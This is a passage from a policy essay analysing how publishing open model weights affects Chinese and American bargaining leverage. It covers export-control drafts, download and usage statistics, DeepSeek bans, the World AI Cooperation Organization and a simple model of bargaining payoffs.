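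The draft could still affect such decisions. Under it, Alibaba would need an export licence to publish the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters, but not to sell access to the model through its own service. Managers who already prefer to sell access would have another argument against the technical team, even if Beijing never refused a licence.

Z.ai, by contrast, had a closed flagship model in 2024 and moved to open release after the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model changed its leaders' minds. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company could become famous by publishing its models and still earn money from hosted access.

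Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Later in 2026 it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, though not for Muse Wonder, its most advanced model. Unlike Alibaba, Meta faced no proposed licensing rule for open releases. Its reversals suggest that a rival state can't count on continued access to a company's models even when the company's own government doesn't intervene.

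### What American law covers

The United States has no general rule against publishing weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. It did not apply to models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before it was due to take effect.

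Under the exemption, an American company could have needed a licence to copy secret weights to a data centre abroad, but not to publish another model's weights. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, say that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law. They conclude that Washington would find it hard to stop open models from spreading, including Chinese ones.

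Washington has since shown that it can restrict particular models without a general rule. Its June order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to both AI models and access to them.

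The American letter and the Chinese draft differ most over hosted services. Washington restricted foreigners' use of models that Anthropic ran on its own systems, while Beijing would leave such use unrestricted and require a license to transfer weights. Each government has mainly targeted the way its own country's best models reach foreigners.

Nobody knows whether Washington would send a similar letter to Meta or OpenAI to stop an open release. Webster thinks the controls on Anthropic suggest it might. The Commerce Department would have to act before the company uploaded the files, so it would need to know about the release in advance. Trump's voluntary review would provide that notice only if the company chose to take part.

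Cheung and Wang report that by July the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin, or requiring labels that show it. These measures would limit what Americans could do with Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen, but would not stop Meta from publishing weights. There appear to be no reports of an official plan to restrict American open models.

### Future releases and existing copies

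Either government could probably stop most future releases by companies under its control. A developer has offices, staff and investors that the state can reach, and training a leading model takes many chips. Beijing would find it harder to stop a leak, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fit on a single portable drive. It might imprison an employee who smuggled out an unpublished model, but that would not recover the files.

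Announcing controls in advance also gives companies time to publish before the controls take effect. ChinaTalk notes that developers with models above the thresholds now have a reason to release them before the catalogue is final. Temporary registration lets the ministry see these releases, but officials would not have licensing power until the catalogue is final.

Refusing new licences would not affect the copies that foreign users already have. According to Cheung and Wang, people have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face. The draft excludes public technology, so its controls do not cover the originals that have been released. Beijing could order Alibaba to remove its own pages, but it could not order an American website to delete other people's versions.

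Foreign developers could also keep improving the old models, as Z.ai did when it retrained the base of GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3. They could distil newer closed Chinese models into them, because the draft leaves hosted access open to foreigners. The Chinese developers might forbid this in their terms of use, as Anthropic does, but they would have the same trouble enforcing it as Anthropic has.

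## What publishing weights gains and costs a state in bargaining

In the invented example of two states swapping models, the publishing state gained 5 from releasing its weights, through foreign customers and influence. Beijing could use only some of these benefits in talks with Washington. A benefit gives a state leverage if its officials can offer more of it or take it away, and if the other government cares whether they do. Selling more hosted access helps Moonshot but probably gives Beijing nothing to bargain with.

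### How widely foreigners use Chinese models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face, starting in November 2023.

| Where the developer is based | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

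Meinhardt and colleagues report a much smaller Chinese lead, with Chinese developers accounting for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Their figures cover downloads of all kinds of model on Hugging Face and end in August 2025.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many users a model has. An automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a bank that runs a model for a year may download it only once. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. The totals therefore mainly reflect demand for small Qwen models and are weak evidence of demand for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

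Luong counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, meaning modified versions that other people have uploaded. A derivative can be a substantially retrained model or just a compressed copy. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, and still find that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The figure of 100,000 may overstate how much people use Qwen, but developers clearly start from it more often than from any other model family.

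Between 16 and 24% of the start-ups that sought money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz build on Chinese models, going by an estimate from Martin Casado, a partner there. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports his later explanation that he meant 80% of the 20 to 30% of applicants that used open models. Luong repeats the best-known version of the figure, which wrongly applies the 80% to all US start-ups.

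Two other popular figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of global use. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts Chinese models at 60% of the tokens used by American companies on the site. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in this data, so both figures probably overstate China's share of the whole market.

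Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, counted visits to language model websites and found that American services received about 93% of them in August 2025. This measure has the opposite bias because it misses Chinese models used inside other companies' products. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service, and its customers don't have to visit a Chinese website to use it.

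Scientific papers provide better evidence of actual use. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they only mentioned. Of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 22% used Qwen. But after adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of such papers from Chinese institutions and only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Use by Chinese researchers gives Beijing no leverage abroad, but 9.2% is a substantial share for models that hardly any foreign scientists used three years earlier.

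### What foreign users would lose if the releases stopped

China can put pressure on factories abroad by restricting rare earths because the factories use them up and need more. Running a model doesn't use it up, so if Beijing stopped all open releases, Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen and would miss only the improvements in later versions.

Suppose that each month without a new release costs a company g more per month than the month before, because its competitors have better models. Suppose also that a replacement from another country would cost it s more per month than the Chinese model. After t months, the company's monthly loss is

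L(t) = min(g × t, s).

If g is $1,000 and s is $6,000, the loss grows for six months and stops at $6,000, because the company then does better to switch. It would also have to pay once for the switch itself. eWeek notes that start-ups have spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models.

Developers have switched models quickly before. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's models were the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4% of open-model use in January 2025 and was no longer among the ten most-used open models a year later. These developers had not been cut off from Llama but left because they preferred other models, and they would presumably leave Qwen too if it stopped improving.

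The draft export controls would also miss most of the models that users depend on. They would mainly restrict models with at least 2 trillion weights, while most downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion. Beijing could add small models to the controls, but it would then have to cut off the developers in poorer countries whom it says it wants to help.

American officials might not mind if China threatened to take its models away. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology, and some of his colleagues would be glad to see American companies stop using Chinese models altogether. China's threat would hurt those companies more than the officials negotiating with China.

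American companies' dependence on Chinese open models helps China resist demands more than it helps China make them. The American start-up Lindy AI said that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek cut its running costs by 90%, and companies with savings like that will oppose a ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that people should use excellent open-source models. If Washington threatens to ban Chinese models during trade talks, Beijing can reasonably doubt that it would accept the cost to American companies. But their dependence doesn't give Washington a reason to open America's closed models.

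### Trust, prices and who benefits from them

Cheung and Wang report that Z.ai's Li Zixuan said a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" (the programming interface through which customers use a hosted model). With published weights, an American company can run the model on American computers without sending data to China. Global Times (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 in October, and that Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 available.

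This trust is limited, because running a model in Virginia would not fix flaws in the code it writes. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

Any leverage from these arrangements belongs mainly to the companies. The licences for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro require a large cloud provider to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling the model as a service. Moonshot can ask for money or refuse. Beijing could press Moonshot to refuse American providers, but those providers could offer GLM-5.3 or another model instead, and Moonshot would lose the income.

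Chinese models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Luong compares Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. More recently, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported, using the companies' own price lists, that DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro and Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is a stronger model, so the second comparison is weaker evidence about value for money.

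If cheap Chinese models reduced the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies might have less to spend on their next models, and the American lead might shrink. That would matter a great deal to the talks, but for now the effect of low prices is commercial. Beijing can't easily offer to end the low prices in exchange for concessions, because anyone with the hardware can host V4 Pro and charge whatever they like. A Chinese promise to raise prices would not bind an American host.

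### Standing among other governments

China's most visible diplomatic gain is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Besides China, the members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

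The next day Xi Jinping described it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Wire China (2026) quotes him urging the same audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. He did not mention published weights, but his remark suits China, whose main rival keeps its best models closed.

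Cheung and Wang compare the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to lend to developing countries. In their comparison, access to models takes the place of loans, except that China has already handed over the benefits. That difference is unfavourable to Beijing, because a bank can approve or refuse each loan, which gives borrowers a continuing reason to stay on good terms with it. Countries that refused to join the organisation can download Kimi K3.1 Pro just as Laos can.

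The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects a subtler benefit. He argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Singapore's national AI programme, for example, has built a model on Qwen, so Alibaba's design choices now affect a public project there. But Singapore has not agreed to support China's positions on AI governance by using Qwen, and it could rebuild the project on a different model.

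Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese services gained most in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Those ties may be more a cause of the adoption than a result of it, so adoption may have produced less influence than it appears to. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that embassy activities sway ordinary users much, though they think these activities may help with government partnerships and large contracts.

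If these members voted together, China would have more support at the United Nations for a demand that all leading developers be more open. There is little sign that such support has affected its talks with the United States. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed the subjects for discussion before the November summit as hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance. Open weights come up indirectly, since a hacker might use a published model, but that makes them a problem to manage and earns China no credit.

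### What rivals learn and copy

When China publishes model weights, the United States can measure roughly how far those models trail its own. A trailing state can usually gain from some uncertainty about its weakness, as Teng argued about nuclear weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve talks on AI. If so, the measurements made it easier for Beijing to get talks but weakened its bargaining position in them.

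Publishing weights can also correct a rival's underestimate of China. Few people in Washington expected a Chinese start-up to do as well as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, and Kimi K3 surprised people there again in July 2026. A government that wants others to take it seriously gains from a strong release that anyone can test. The gain shrinks with each release because the rival has already raised its estimate.

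Rivals can copy the designs too. Chinese developers did this when they built many of their early models on Meta's Llama, and American developers now learn from Chinese models as well. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs among leading open models. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Qwen, among other models, in training a system code-named Avocado. An American company with far more chips may gain more from an efficient Chinese design than the Chinese company that invented it.

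But Chinese developers also learn from each other's releases. DeepSeek improved a Qwen model by training it on answers from its own R1 model, and ByteDance used Qwen to build a video-captioning model that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. If Alibaba had kept Qwen closed, other Chinese companies would have lost much more help than Meta would.

### Restrictions abroad

American restrictions on Chinese models cause a more direct loss. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them. It published the order in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned DeepSeek on government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese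 AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

The department's main concern was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities could obtain it. An agency avoids that problem if it runs the published weights itself. But MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says the order also covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek's technology, and the department warned that the models might contain malware or produce harmful content. Read literally, the order might require CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to get an exception before testing another DeepSeek model.

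Open release does not fully explain the order. A closed DeepSeek model would have raised the same worries about data, probably more strongly, since every user would have had to send data to the company. But open release made it easier for American officials to collect evidence of weak safeguards. Just Security says that one DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud, and uses such results to argue for wider restrictions.

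Just Security proposes two kinds of Commerce Department ban. The department could ban a named developer's products, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, or a whole category of products, as it did in 2025 with Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. Either ban could stop American cloud companies from offering the weights, but it would not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

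These restrictions give Washington something to trade. It could offer to lift a ban on DeepSeek in return for a Chinese concession, although it gave up very little by imposing the ban. The two governments have held AI talks alongside their trade consultations, so an exchange would be easy to arrange. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far. That objection doesn't show that Beijing would concede much to have the order reversed. Sales to American civilian agencies can't have been worth much to DeepSeek, but a ban on all American hosting would be a much bigger loss for Chinese developers.

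### Military users

In late 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama for military purposes. The Diplomat described the army as deploying the model, which may be an overstatement. Meta said the researchers had broken its terms of use, but it had no way to enforce them against the Chinese army.

The Diplomat took the choice of an American model over Chinese ones as a sign that China saw itself as far behind. Foreign armies gain most from a published model when they have nothing as good at home, so this disadvantage is greatest for a state that leads in AI. The American armed forces would therefore gain little from Kimi K3.1 Pro. A country that has a territorial dispute with China and no leading AI developers could gain more, and Beijing could not stop it from using the model.

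Meta's experience also shows that military use can make it harder for a state to support publishing leading models. An American official who proposed publishing one today would have to explain why the Chinese army should have it. China now faces a weaker form of this problem, which will grow if its models improve relative to American ones.

### China, the United States and France

China has gained more from publishing weights than it would have if its models were the best. Because its companies trail, they have less of an advantage to lose by publishing and more need to attract users. But the benefits depend heavily on Alibaba, whose Qwen family accounts for about 80% of downloads of Chinese models. Alibaba now withholds its best models. If its managers decided to withhold the small ones too, the Chinese government would lose much of its influence over foreign developers through a decision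 it hadn't made.

The United States keeps its main source of leverage when Meta and OpenAI publish models, because those models are weaker than the best closed ones. Lambert and Brand compared downloads of open models with a target for models of similar size and age. Two American models, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times the target, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well below it. This suggests that users of large models would accept an American alternative if it were good enough.

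*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) points out that the American and Chinese governments' AI plans both call for open models. It recommends that Washington increase its support for open developers and encourage permissive licences, to counter the influence China hopes to gain. In the formula for a user's loss, better American open models would reduce s, the extra cost of switching away from a Chinese model. Washington could therefore weaken China's leverage by publishing second-best models while withholding the models Beijing most wants.

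France, by contrast, gives up little bargaining leverage by publishing, because its main developer, Mistral, has no closed model strong enough for either great power to offer much in return. Publishing did bring a lot of attention for a while. In January 2024, European models were the base for 58% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, and Mistral accounted for nearly all of that. By February 2026, the European share was 4%. Dunivin finds Mistral in only 0.8% of the 2026 papers that used one model family.

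European downloads more than doubled in the year to March 2026, so Mistral was not losing its users outright, but other developers were growing much faster. A small state can become important by publishing good models when larger states don't, but it can't stop Meta or Alibaba from publishing better ones. France could still offer other governments a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. A country that fears pressure from both might value this, though Mistral's models would have to stay close enough to the best open models to be a practical choice.

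### When publishing helps and when it hurts

China gains on balance if Washington would have refused to swap models anyway, which is plausible because American developers guard their secrets closely. In that case, Moonshot gave up nothing China could have traded when it released Kimi's weights, and China gained users, some goodwill abroad and a reason for American companies to oppose a ban.

Publishing could also let Beijing demand something in return for withholding a model, which a closed state cannot do. Bessent has said he wants to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, and a published model with removable safeguards is one of the easiest ways for them to get such a model. Suppose the next Chinese release would help the United States by 8, as in the earlier example, but harm it by 11 because criminals would use the model too. Washington would then concede up to 3 to prevent the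 release. Beijing gains 5 and loses 3 by publishing, so it would want at least 2 to hold back.

A deal is possible between 2 and 3, but Washington would lose 6 by giving access to the American model. Beijing might therefore get test results or the end of a restriction in return for restraint, but it would not get the weights of a closed model. It would also have to explain to the other members of its new organisation why it had traded away a release it had promised them. A delay while both governments tested the model might offend them less than a cancellation.

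The case for a net loss assumes instead that Washington would have traded something useful for a first look at Kimi K3.1 Pro. If so, Moonshot ended China's chance of that trade by publishing the model on 4 November, and most of the benefits of publishing went to Moonshot. The loss would be larger if the United States persuaded its allies to ban Chinese models, or if someone used published Chinese weights in a serious attack. China would then face demands for compensation and tighter controls, while the United States would still have its copies of the models.

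On the present evidence, the first account fits China better, although most of China's gains from publishing weights are commercial or diplomatic and few would help it obtain access to American models. That could change if Chinese models caught up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing tends to loosen control over technology when it feels behind and tighten it when it feels strong. It adds that a weak economy now pushes against tightening, because growth depends partly on letting AI companies expand. If the older pattern holds, Beijing will restrict releases at about the time when losing them would begin to matter to Washington.
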